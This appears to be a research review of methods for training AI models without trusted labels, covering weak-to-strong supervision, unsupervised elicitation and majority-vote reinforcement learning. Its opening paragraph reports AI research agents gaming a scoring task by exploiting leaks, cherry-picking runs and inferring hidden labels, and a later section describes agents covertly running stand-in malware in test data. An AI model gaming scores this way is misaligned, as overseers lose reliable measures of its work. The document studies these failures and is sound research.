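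The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They exploited patterns in the data that gave away the answers, selected lucky training runs and built on them, and inferred some of the true labels from changes in the score. On the coding task, they ran the programs to see whether they worked, which made both the teacher and the student unnecessary. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, but Anthropic reports that they detected and disqualified the entries. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours. Some of the shortcuts in mathematics and coding also worked on the additional test data, so a harder test from the same field would not have exposed them.

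Burns and colleagues had also checked their methods against true labels many times during development. They kept GPT-4 and about half of the text tasks out of that process, which gave them a fairer final test. Both studies show what weak labels can achieve after someone has used trusted labels to find the right method. A company could still benefit from developing a method on tasks that people can check and then applying it to tasks they can't, but the results on code and Sonnet 4 show that the method may not transfer.

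A follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten known, measurable faults, such as deception and flattery, and scored the methods on public benchmarks. The best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and they also worked on a held-out benchmark and on larger models. For research that is harder to check, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that agents may produce convincing work with undetected systematic errors, even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone.

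### Learning which weak labels to trust

Another approach is to discard the weak labels that are most likely to be wrong. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% on which the teacher was most confident. This helped when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, but stopped helping at 70% to 80%. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, get better results by using the teacher's internal state instead of its stated confidence:

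1. The teacher answers questions for which trusted labels exist, usually from a different dataset than the one of interest.
2. A small network, the trust function, learns to predict from the teacher's internal state whether each answer is right.
3. The teacher labels the new questions, and the trust function gives each label a score between 0 and 1.
4. The student trains only on the labels with the highest scores.

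The researchers measure success by recovery, which is the student's improvement from weak labels divided by its improvement from the same number of trusted labels. Recovery starts from the student's score before training, whereas PGR starts from the teacher's score, so the two can differ greatly. In one test on general-knowledge questions, a teacher with one billion parameters answered 43.1% correctly, and a student with 13 billion answered 73.8% correctly before training. Training on randomly chosen weak labels raised the student's score to 74.7%, while trusted labels raised it to 81.2%. Recovery was therefore only 12%, but the PGR formula gives 83%, because the student already scored far higher than the teacher. With the trust function, the student reached 80.9%, a recovery of 96%.

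On these questions, students trained on trusted weak labels showed no statistically significant difference from students trained on true labels in five of eight model pairs, and did better in one. On competition mathematics, students recovered 89% to 92%, even with a teacher that solved fewer than 5% of the problems. On chess puzzles, students from the Qwen3 family roughly matched or beat training on the true labels, but the two larger students from the OLMo2 family recovered only 76% to 78%.

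In the chess experiment, a student with 14 billion parameters solved 44.1% of puzzles after training on weak labels selected by the trust function, and 39.9% after training on true labels for other puzzles. Of the selected labels, 4.7% were "wrong" moves, though a chess engine rated many of these as stronger than the official solutions. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the "wrong" moves with the official solutions, the score fell slightly, to 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. The selected puzzles were easier on average, but choosing equally easy puzzles at random did not reproduce the gain for the larger students. Using each student as the teacher for the next larger one raised the final score to 48.2%.

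The method still needs trusted labels because the trust function learns from a labelled dataset. The function works less well if the format of the task changes, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Most of the experiments fixed in advance the number of labels to keep. To choose a threshold instead, developers need a small labelled set from the new task to bound the share of wrong labels above each threshold. In one demonstration with a limit of 10% wrong labels, this procedure gave a threshold of 0.895 and kept 16.1% of the examples.

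A limit on the average share of wrong labels can be met even if every mixing request is mislabelled. If the developers kept 16.1% of the million requests, including all 100 mixing requests with wrong labels, those 100 would make up only 0.06% of the selection. The trust function could easily keep them, since it may rate them as typical, as the pseudo-labelling filter did. If it gave them low scores instead, the student would train on none of them and would have to classify them by analogy with other garden questions.

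### Choosing between weak supervisors

Developers can often choose among several teachers, such as small models, labelling rules and human annotators. The most accurate teacher may not produce the best student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that a teacher's value depends on which of its errors the student inherits.

They study students that fit a linear model to a fixed set of features and measure error by its average square. In the simplest case, such a student can represent some patterns and not others. It copies the part of the teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. Its risk is

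student's risk = A + inherited error

where A is the error that would remain even with perfect labels. Suppose that one teacher has an error of 5, of which the student can represent only 1, and another has an error of 3, all of which the student can represent. The first teacher is less accurate, but its student has a risk of A + 1, compared with A + 3 for the other. In an example by Li and Cai, two sets of teachers have the same average error of 5, yet the student's risk is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

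Which case applies can't be determined from the teachers' outputs. Li and Cai construct two worlds, much like those with the two garden products, in which the inputs, the teachers' labels and the students are identical and only the true labels differ. The student trained by the first teacher is worse than that teacher in one world and better in the other. The best mixture gives the first teacher a weight of 5/8 in one world and 3/8 in the other, and no amount of unlabelled data is enough to determine which mixture to use.

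A modest number of trusted labels can be enough to choose among teachers. Li and Cai prove that, with n trusted labels, the expected loss from choosing the wrong mixture of m teachers is at most (m − 1)/n times a constant that depends on the size and noise of the labels. If that constant is 1, 400 labels are enough to choose among five teachers with an expected loss of at most 0.01. The number of labels needed does not grow with the number of features in the student, so choosing a teacher can require far fewer labels than training the student directly.

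These guarantees apply to linear students and squared error, and Li and Cai tested them only on artificial data. In one constructed group of teachers with structured errors, the correlation between the teachers' rankings by accuracy and by value was 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no particular structure. It is still unknown how often developers are misled by relying on accuracy in practice.

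The bound is also on average loss, and Li and Cai warn that randomly chosen labels may never cover a rare kind of input, such as the mixing requests.

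## Labelling by a language model's own consistency

A weak teacher's labels help most when the strong model already represents the difference between right and wrong answers, so researchers have asked whether they can leave out the teacher. In a group of methods called unsupervised elicitation, a program searches for labels that fit together according to the model. True answers fit together. For example, if it is true that cats are mammals, it is false that they are not, and the correct answers to thousands of related questions follow a common pattern. However, many labellings that have nothing to do with truth also fit together.

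### Looking for truth inside a model

Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced the best-known early method, contrast-consistent search or CCS, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It works as follows:

1. A program turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. The language model processes both texts, and the program records the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally.
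3. The program subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. This is meant to remove the difference between the two words themselves.
4. The program trains a probe, a small linear classifier, to turn the activations for each text into a probability that the text is true.

If the probe gives the "Yes" text a probability of p₊ and the "No" text a probability of p₋, the loss for that question is

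(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always output 0.5 would also meet that condition, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

The loss uses neither labels nor the answer that the model would give if asked. It does not determine which of the probe's two outputs means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the interpretation that gave the higher accuracy on the test set, which requires labels, but they also describe a way to choose without them.

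CCS was 71.2% accurate on average across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on true labels. CCS also stayed accurate when the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. In the one model that this clearly misled, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Sometimes a single pair of texts was enough to train a useful probe. Burns and colleagues saw this as evidence that truth is a salient feature in language models. They did not test models that were deliberately lying, and they note that CCS can work only if the model is actively evaluating whether a text is true.

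### Other features that meet the same condition

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not favour truth over any other yes-or-no property of the questions. Let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a probe gives p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h. Its loss is

(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

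This probe has the lowest possible loss, yet it answers "yes" to exactly the questions with an even number of letters. A second theorem shows how to change any probe into one that gives any chosen set of answers, without changing a symmetrical version of the loss.

The theorems don't establish that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it. Which probe training finds depends on the model, the prompt and the training method, and in practice it tends to be one that tracks the most salient feature. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this by adding distractions to a task in which the probe should classify film reviews as positive or negative:

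- They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the level of chance. Many of the CCS probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy instead.
- They added the opinion of a fictional expert, Alice, also chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and not whether the review was positive.

In a third experiment, on sorting texts by topic, the prompt included a description of Alice, who always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but were accurate on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

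Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes in the film review experiment may not represent Alice's beliefs and may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. In either case, the probes gave wrong answers despite their low loss.

Later methods could add requirements, such as that the answers obey more rules of logic. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to remove crude distractions such as "Banana" but not the underlying problem. A model can better predict text from the internet if it represents what different political groups, cultures and superstitious people think. Each of these sets of beliefs can be largely consistent, so consistency alone can't separate them from what the model itself represents as true.

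### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to solve this with a stronger requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximization or ICM, searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. The score of a labelled set D is

U(D) = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the rest of D) − I(D)

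To calculate the first part, the program shows the model all the examples with one label hidden and records the probability the model gives to that label. It repeats this for each example and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. The total is high if the labels follow a rule that the model can recognise. The second part, I(D), counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one mathematics problem that are both labelled correct. The number α sets the balance between the two parts.

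Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposite claims. One pair compares how harmless lying and honesty are, and the other does the same for cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Ruling out contradictions leaves four possible labellings. In two of these, the labels follow a pattern, and good conduct is either more harmless in both pairs or less harmless in both. The two patterns are equally consistent, and only the model's pretraining makes the first more probable.

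There are far too many labellings to score them all, so ICM uses an approximate search:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick an example, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts another, try the consistent ways of labelling that pair and choose the one with the highest score.
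4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score by Δ, keep it with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T falls as the search goes on.

The last step lets the search move away from bad early labels. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the start and about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. The search needed two to four steps per label on average. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, final accuracy dropped only moderately.

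Wen and colleagues used the labels to train the same model that produced them. They tested ICM on judging answers to questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), checking solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot answers (Alpaca), and identifying which of two blog posts was written by a man. The table compares models trained on different labels.

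| Task | ICM labels | Benchmark's own labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Chatbot answers | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Blog authors | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | not tested |

For the chatbot answers, the benchmark's training labels came from one person per example, while the test labels were majority votes of four people. ICM therefore beat ordinary, imperfect crowdsourced labels. The blog task is the most relevant to supervising systems that outperform people. Human annotators were right only 60% of the time, so their labels would have been poor training data, but the model could already do the task and ICM elicited that ability.

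The mistakes in the ICM labels also did less harm than random mistakes. Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted the true labels until they were only as accurate as the ICM labels, and models learned less from the corrupted labels than from the ICM labels. This is probably because ICM's mistakes fit the model's own understanding of the task. That fit also makes the mistakes hard to find, since a model is unlikely to flag a label it would have chosen itself.

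### Preferences the model can't guess

ICM can find only concepts that are already salient to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with a deliberately impossible task. They imagined someone who prefers poems that mention the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one used the word "sun". They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

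A chatbot filter could have a less obvious version of this problem. "Dangerous request" might mean a request from someone who sounds hostile, or a request whose answer could injure someone. The two meanings give the same labels for most of the log, but not for the 100 mixing requests, which come from polite gardeners. If hostility is more salient to the model, the most predictable labelling will mark all 100 harmless. This could happen even if the model knows that the two products give off a gas when mixed, because its labels would be based on whether the person sounds hostile, not on whether the answer could injure someone.

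### A chat assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The original search shows the model all the labelled examples at once, which is impractical for long conversations. They used a variant that divides the data into parts, fine-tunes a model on all but one part, relabels the part left out, and repeats. This variant labelled 5,000 pairs of answers. A reward model trained on these labels then scored the assistant's answers during 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning.

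A second assistant learned from a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-quality human labels. The two assistants had similar average scores, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another of Anthropic's reward models scored both assistants, so the scores measure agreement with that model, not people's direct opinions.

The reward models themselves differed more. When each was trained on 5,000 pairs, the one using human labels was more accurate on average than the one using ICM labels, which scored 79%. On two difficult test sets, where most of the reward models were close to chance, the one using human labels reached 66%. But a reward model trained on 5,000 pairs labelled by ICM beat one trained on only 512 human labels by 6%.

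In a shorter summary, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen and colleagues write that ICM gives only limited control over the resulting model's behaviour, so people still need to write a task description or constitution. They would also have to check that the model interprets those instructions as intended.

### Simpler methods and larger training sets

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues published *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, a study of which parts of ICM matter. Their first baseline was to show the model a few examples with random labels. This closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a model with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Even with meaningless labels, examples show the model the kind of task and how to format its answer.

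Their best simple method combined bootstrapping with a program that corrects contradictory predictions. In bootstrapping, the model's predictions from one round become the labelled examples for the next. The program corrects contradictions by, for instance, accepting only the mathematics answer in which the model is most confident. The combination closed 83% to 100% of the gap, or 91% to 99% when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the resulting labels. Bootstrapping was also much faster than ICM, labelling 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes, whereas ICM took hours on four high-end processors to label 256.

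These successes depended on the training set being small. Wen and colleagues had used about 2,000 examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, models trained on true labels improved by around 10 percentage points, but models trained on their own labels mostly didn't improve, and some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy. A likely explanation is that a small training set mainly helps a model use what it already knows, while a large one teaches it something new, which its own labels can't do. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM itself on the larger sets, so it might do better, but they see no strong reason to expect simple methods to bring out superhuman knowledge in future models.

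They also found problems with the original results. On TruthfulQA, the rule against contradictions used the true labels. Two answers to one question had to share a label if both were true or both were false, so a model that recognised one obviously false answer could label others correctly without judging them. When they ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and other researchers reported similar problems. As in weak-to-strong training, developers would need true labels to know when to stop.

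### Tests with more salient distractions

Most of the benchmarks in these studies are unusually convenient. About half of the examples are true, every example has a definite answer, and no other feature stands out more than correctness. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets without these conveniences. They used Llama 3.1 models to test a range of methods, including CCS, bootstrapping, and a probe that uses the direction in which the activations for "Yes" and "No" differ most. They used bootstrapping in place of ICM because it gives similar accuracy with much less computation.

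Their first test used pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. They added a line to each prompt saying that a professor had reached the answer given by one of the two solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the distraction was unusual punctuation in one solution, and within 2 points when it was a change of tense. The professor's opinion was probably the most salient of the three distractions. It is also the most worrying, because real training data contain many statements by confident experts who are sometimes wrong.

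A second dataset contained politicians' claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each claim had one label for whether it was factually correct and an unrelated one for whether it leaned left or right. Every method's answers matched political leaning better than correctness when the prompt asked about leaning, and almost every method's answers still did even when the prompt explicitly asked whether the claims were factually correct.

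Online comments gave a similar result. Every method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as sexual content, or better, whichever of the two the prompt asked about.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had proposed a remedy for such distractions. The method sorts the pairs of texts into clusters and subtracts each cluster's own average, which should remove whatever distinguishes the clusters. Canavan and colleagues tried it on the problems that included a professor's opinion and found no appreciable improvement.

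### Few or no examples of the danger

Developers looking for rare dangers can't balance their training data without labels, because they don't know which examples to add. Canavan and colleagues tested the effect of imbalance using sequences of ten computer commands, with training data in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. In the malicious sequences, an AI agent downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware while pretending to do an ordinary task.

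When 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, no method that learned from these data had an AUC above 0.75. Performance was already poor on the balanced data. The researchers' summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), attributes this partly to other salient features, such as length.

More surprisingly, CCS did as well on mathematics problems when every solution in the training data was wrong as it did on balanced data, or better. In theory it should have failed. If all the solutions are wrong, every text that calls a solution correct is false and every text that calls one incorrect is true. Subtracting each group's average should then remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between the words "correct" and "incorrect". Canavan and colleagues do not explain why enough information survived for CCS to work.

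But in the opposite case, where every solution was correct, CCS did much worse than on balanced data. This case is more common in safety work, where nearly all requests are harmless and nearly all commands are safe.

### Confident answers to questions without one

Some questions have no factual answer, and others are too hard for the model. A good method should give both kinds a probability near 50%, so that developers know to ignore them or ask a person. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with statements about how society should work, including some on how the law should treat the right to bear arms.

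They measured how much of the total spread in a method's scores came from the mathematics solutions. This share would be close to 100% for a method that gave firm answers on mathematics and neutral ones on politics, and 50% for one that treated both alike. It was below 60% for every unsupervised method and every method trained on easy examples, although some of them separated right from wrong solutions well, with an AUC above 0.8. Bootstrapping ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

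This dataset is less realistic than the others. Mathematics and politics look so different that some methods learned only to tell the two subjects apart. But the bootstrapping result shows how a model's political leaning could enter a training set labelled as fact with high confidence.

### Partial help from easy tasks and ensembles

Developers may have trusted labels for easy examples but none for hard ones. In easy-to-hard generalization, they train on the easy examples and hope the result carries over to the hard ones. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on statements that one number is larger than another, then used it on their difficult datasets. On the computer commands, it had an AUC of 0.87 with the larger Llama model, the best result for mostly safe data. The probe wasn't trained on the commands, so their imbalance couldn't affect it. With the smaller Llama model, the AUC was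 only 0.67.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that such transfer weakens significantly as the gap in difficulty widens, both from easy to hard and from hard to easy. The study divided six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty and trained models from several families on one level at a time. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on simpler problems improved results on more complex ones with every method except ordinary supervised fine-tuning. But training brought almost no benefit, and sometimes did harm, when the same procedure appeared in a different form. Trusted labels on simple requests may therefore help a filter with longer versions of those requests but not with the same danger in unfamiliar wording.

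Canavan and colleagues also combined the two sources. They trained one probe to minimise both the CCS loss on the hard examples and its errors on the easy ones. The easy labels might rule out irrelevant features, while the hard examples show which features matter for the task.

They also tried ensembles of 128 or 256 probes, hoping that at least one probe would track the right concept. One version weighted each probe by its agreement with the rest, and another by its accuracy on the easy task. Ensembles built from the main directions of variation in the activations were the only methods that followed factual correctness more than political leaning on the PolitiFact claims, but they did not repeat this success on the online comments. Neither approach worked reliably on all the tests.

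Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that fine-tune the whole model or train it on a weaker model's labels, so some existing method might still pass.

### A theoretical defence of coherence

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer an explanation for the successes. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a pretrained model gives to the whole set:

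χ = Σₙ log₂ P(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1)

ICM's score is similar but predicts each answer from all the others, not just the earlier ones. Bootstrapping approximately maximises coherence under certain conditions.

By a standard result in information theory, −χ is about the number of bits needed to write down the answers when the model is used to compress them. Maximising coherence therefore means choosing the simplest explanation, as measured by the model. Statisticians call a preference for simple explanations regularization, and use it to stop a learner from fitting chance patterns in its training data.

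Qiu and colleagues prove that if someone has N randomly chosen trusted labels, then with probability 1 − δ the accuracy of any set of answers on those N examples differs from its true accuracy by at most

√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

With 1,000 labels and 95% confidence, the difference is at most 15 percentage points for a set that takes 20 bits to describe and 32 points for one that takes 100 bits. They also prove that the model closest to the process that generated the true answers is the best one for measuring simplicity, in that it maximises a lower bound on accuracy in bad cases. A pretrained language model is usually the closest one available.

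The theorem is about combining coherence with trusted labels, which ICM and CCS don't use. Qiu and colleagues argue that pretraining substitutes for the labels because the model has already learned a vast amount of human knowledge, but they state the precise version of this claim as a conjecture. They also acknowledge that maximising a lower bound doesn't make a method the best in practice, and they have not compared coherence with other kinds of regularization.

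The experiments are small but suggestive. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and, on request, wrong but convincing ones. A model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probability when it scored each one alone. But honest solutions to related problems helped the model predict one another more than deceptive ones did. Nobody knows whether this would work on a model that had learned to deceive without being prompted.

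In another experiment, a model with one billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to school mathematics problems based on its other answers. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Peak accuracy averaged 45.9% across runs, at around round 20, so further revision often made the answers worse. Qiu and colleagues recommend stopping early, which again requires some way to measure accuracy.

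Critics may object that a conspiracy theory can also be coherent. Qiu and colleagues reply that a false theory has to contradict much of what a model learned in pretraining, which lowers its coherence. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth, but the PolitiFact results suggest that it often isn't. A model can consistently label claims by political leaning instead of truth without believing anything false about the world.

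Rare exceptions pose another problem. Suppose a model gives each of 100 mixing requests a 99% probability of being harmless. Labelling them all harmless then takes at most 1.5 bits, while labelling even the first one dangerous takes 6.6 bits. The simplest set of labels therefore misses a dangerous request unless the model recognises the danger from pretraining and applies that knowledge to the task.

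### Relying on feedback instead

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed training from human feedback, argued against depending on this kind of knowledge in *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, an essay on the website Arbital. When he wrote it, supervised learning produced nearly all of the field's practical successes, but many researchers expected unsupervised learning to take over. Some hoped that future systems would discover the concepts people use, so that people could give instructions simply by referring to them.

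Christiano recommends assuming only that developers can train a system to do well on tasks for which they can give feedback, without relying on strong assumptions about its internal representations. His example is a system that learns to recognise scenes containing people. If it trains on human labels, a more capable version will predict those labels more accurately, including the labellers' mistakes. It is hard to predict whether an unsupervised system would instead learn which scenes really contain people, and so be right even where the labellers are wrong. It is harder still to predict what such a system would learn for vague concepts such as "good".

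He presented this as research advice, not a prediction. He expected unsupervised learning to improve greatly, which he thought should make people more optimistic, and he expected future systems to learn new concepts from very few examples.

Since then, pretraining on unlabelled text has become the basis of language models, and the ICM results show that these models contain usable concepts of mathematical correctness and helpfulness. To that extent, the hopes he doubted have come true. His warning about assumptions has also held up well. When Canavan and colleagues gave models an explicit description of the concept they wanted, most methods found a different one.

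Human feedback also has a weakness, because a system trained on it learns the labellers' shared errors. Qiu and colleagues' approach could in principle correct these errors, since they may conflict with other things the model has learned. Which approach is better depends on which failure is more likely in a particular task. People were usually little better than guessing on the blog posts, and the model's own concept was sound, so coherence was the better guide. With the political claims, people could check the facts, and even a modest number of their labels would have revealed which methods were sorting by party.

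### Why failures can stay silent

A CCS probe that tracks "Banana" instead of truth can have a loss as low as that of a correct probe. ICM's labels can also predict one another and contain no contradictions even when it has found the wrong concept. Without labels, developers can calculate only the figures that the method already optimises, so good values are no evidence that it found the right concept.

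Repeating the procedure doesn't necessarily help, because different random starts or different methods may all lead to the same salient feature. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS agreed with a much simpler method more often than their accuracies would predict if their errors were independent.

Researchers have noticed the failures so far because they kept true labels for testing. Even in the stress tests, the methods had some help from true labels. Canavan and colleagues used them to decide which end of each unsupervised probe meant "true" and which layer of the network to examine. A developer without labels would have to guess both, and choosing the wrong end would reverse every answer.

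Unsupervised elicitation is most useful where people can't provide such labels. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. A method might score well on school mathematics, go into use as a detector, and raise no alarms because it is tracking something other than illegality. Its users couldn't tell this failure from an absence of violations until an undetected violation caused serious harm. Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on checkable tasks that imitate the difficulties of the real one, including misleading cues, rare dangers and unanswerable questions. Such tests can rule out a bad method, but a method that passes may still fail if the real task contains a distraction that nobody thought to include in the tests.

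## Reinforcement learning on a model's majority vote

Coherence-based labelling looks for consistent answers to different questions. A simpler check is to ask a model the same question many times and find its most common answer. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) uses this answer as the label and immediately trains the model on it. The updated model's most common answers then become the labels for the next questions, so the labels can get better or worse during training.

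### From votes to rewards

Zuo and colleagues introduced TTRL in 2025. "Test-time" means that the model trains on the questions it has to answer, without seeing the correct answers, though researchers also use the method on ordinary training sets. For each question, it works as follows:

1. The model writes many responses, for example 64, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and finds the commonest one. Researchers call this the majority answer even if it has less than half of the votes.
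3. Responses that end in the majority answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model to make the rewarded responses more probable.

The usual algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the average for that question. If five of eight responses agree, the average is 0.625. Those five then each have an "advantage" of 0.375, and the other three each have −0.625. (Many versions also divide by the standard deviation.) If all eight agree, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on training.

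The best-known result comes from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) report in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote over 64 responses from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, even single responses were more accurate on average than the initial majority vote, which had supplied the first training labels.

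### How the commonest answer takes over

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what this training does to a single question. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which normally means rewards for matching a known answer or passing a test.) They start from a standard objective, which is to find the model π that maximises

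E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(y) is the reward for response y, π₀ is the current model, and KL measures how far the new model's responses have moved from the current one's. The number β sets the price of moving. This problem has a well-known exact solution:

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since the reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for everything else, the solution multiplies the probability of every majority response by e^(1/β) and then rescales. If the majority answer has a share p of the model's responses, its new share is

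p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, the multiplier is about 2.72, which raises a majority answer's share from 0.40 to 0.64. Repeating the calculation gives 0.83 and then 0.93.

The formula does not take into account whether an answer is correct. Suppose the 40% answer is wrong, 35% of responses give the right answer, and the rest are scattered. After the same three rounds, 93% of responses give the wrong answer and 4% give the right one.

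Real training is slower, because each update moves only part of the way to the exact solution. But He and colleagues prove that if the same answer stays the most common and its share keeps rising, the share approaches 1. They call this sharpening, since the model's outputs concentrate on the answer that was already most common. Sharpening helps if the model's most common answers are usually right.

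Other intrinsic rewards, which come only from the model's own outputs, also sharpen the model's starting preferences. He et al. show this for several methods that skip the vote and reward the model for being confident in each word it writes, although these methods measure confidence differently.

### Early gains and later collapse

To see how long the benefit lasts, He and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with true labels and once with majority votes. They tested both versions on problems from the AIME and AMC competitions. At first, the majority-vote version matched or beat the true-label version. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, because its responses increasingly agreed on wrong answers.

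Careful tuning only delayed the decline in performance. The researchers tested five intrinsic rewards, varying the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of responses and the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

The five rewards failed in different ways:

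| Reward | What raises it | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement on the final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Predictions for each next word that are far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole response | Very short responses |
| Two entropy rewards | High average confidence per word | Repetitive text |

The probability reward multiplies the probabilities of all the words, so every extra word lowers it. Ten words at 90% each give a reward of 0.35, while a hundred give less than 0.0001. Averaging removes this bias against longer text, but a model can then raise its average by repeating words that are easy to predict.

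He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using one of the entropy rewards. Its preferred answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only three cases. In the other 22, it became more confident in the answer it already gave.

Yet training on one problem could correct the model's answer to another. The researchers picked six problems on which the most highly rewarded response was usually wrong, trained the model on each separately, and tested it on two problems it had not trained on. Its answers to both changed from wrong to right. A theory that treats each question separately can't explain this.

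### Small training sets

Collapse depended strongly on the number of problems. He and colleagues trained on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Training stayed stable on subsets of 32 and 128 problems but collapsed on subsets of 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds. Training on 512 problems also moved the model about twice as far from the original, measured by KL distance, as training on 32.

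This makes test-time training, the original use of TTRL, one of its safer uses. Training on the 40 problems in one AMC test raised accuracy on that test and on AIME problems without a collapse. In a harsher trial, the researchers chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model soon answered all of them wrong, but its accuracy on other competition problems rose.

"Safe" here means only that the model keeps its general ability. On the 32 problems, training made the model confident in wrong answers it had been unsure of. If the company in the filter example trained a language model on the model's own votes about requests, and the model called a mixing request harmless in six votes out of ten, those votes could still become unanimous even with a small training set.

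He et al. found that the models that took longest to collapse also gained most from training on true labels. They recorded the step at which the share of correct rewards fell below 1%, which ranged from 14 to 195 across seven models. Developers could use this collapse step to choose which model to train, since the test processed 5.6 times less text than full training. The test still requires the true answers, although the researchers describe it as needing no true labels, because they define a correct reward as one that matches the reward from the true answer.

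### Wrong labels that cancel

In October 2026, Wilson and colleagues argued that studying one question at a time misses most of what happens during training. Each training step adds up the adjustments, or gradients, from a batch of questions and applies the total to parameters that all the questions share. In batches of 64 to 128, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions caused the rest.

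A wrong label does little harm by itself. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer. The batch update still raised the expected rate of correct answers on 82% of them, according to a linear approximation.

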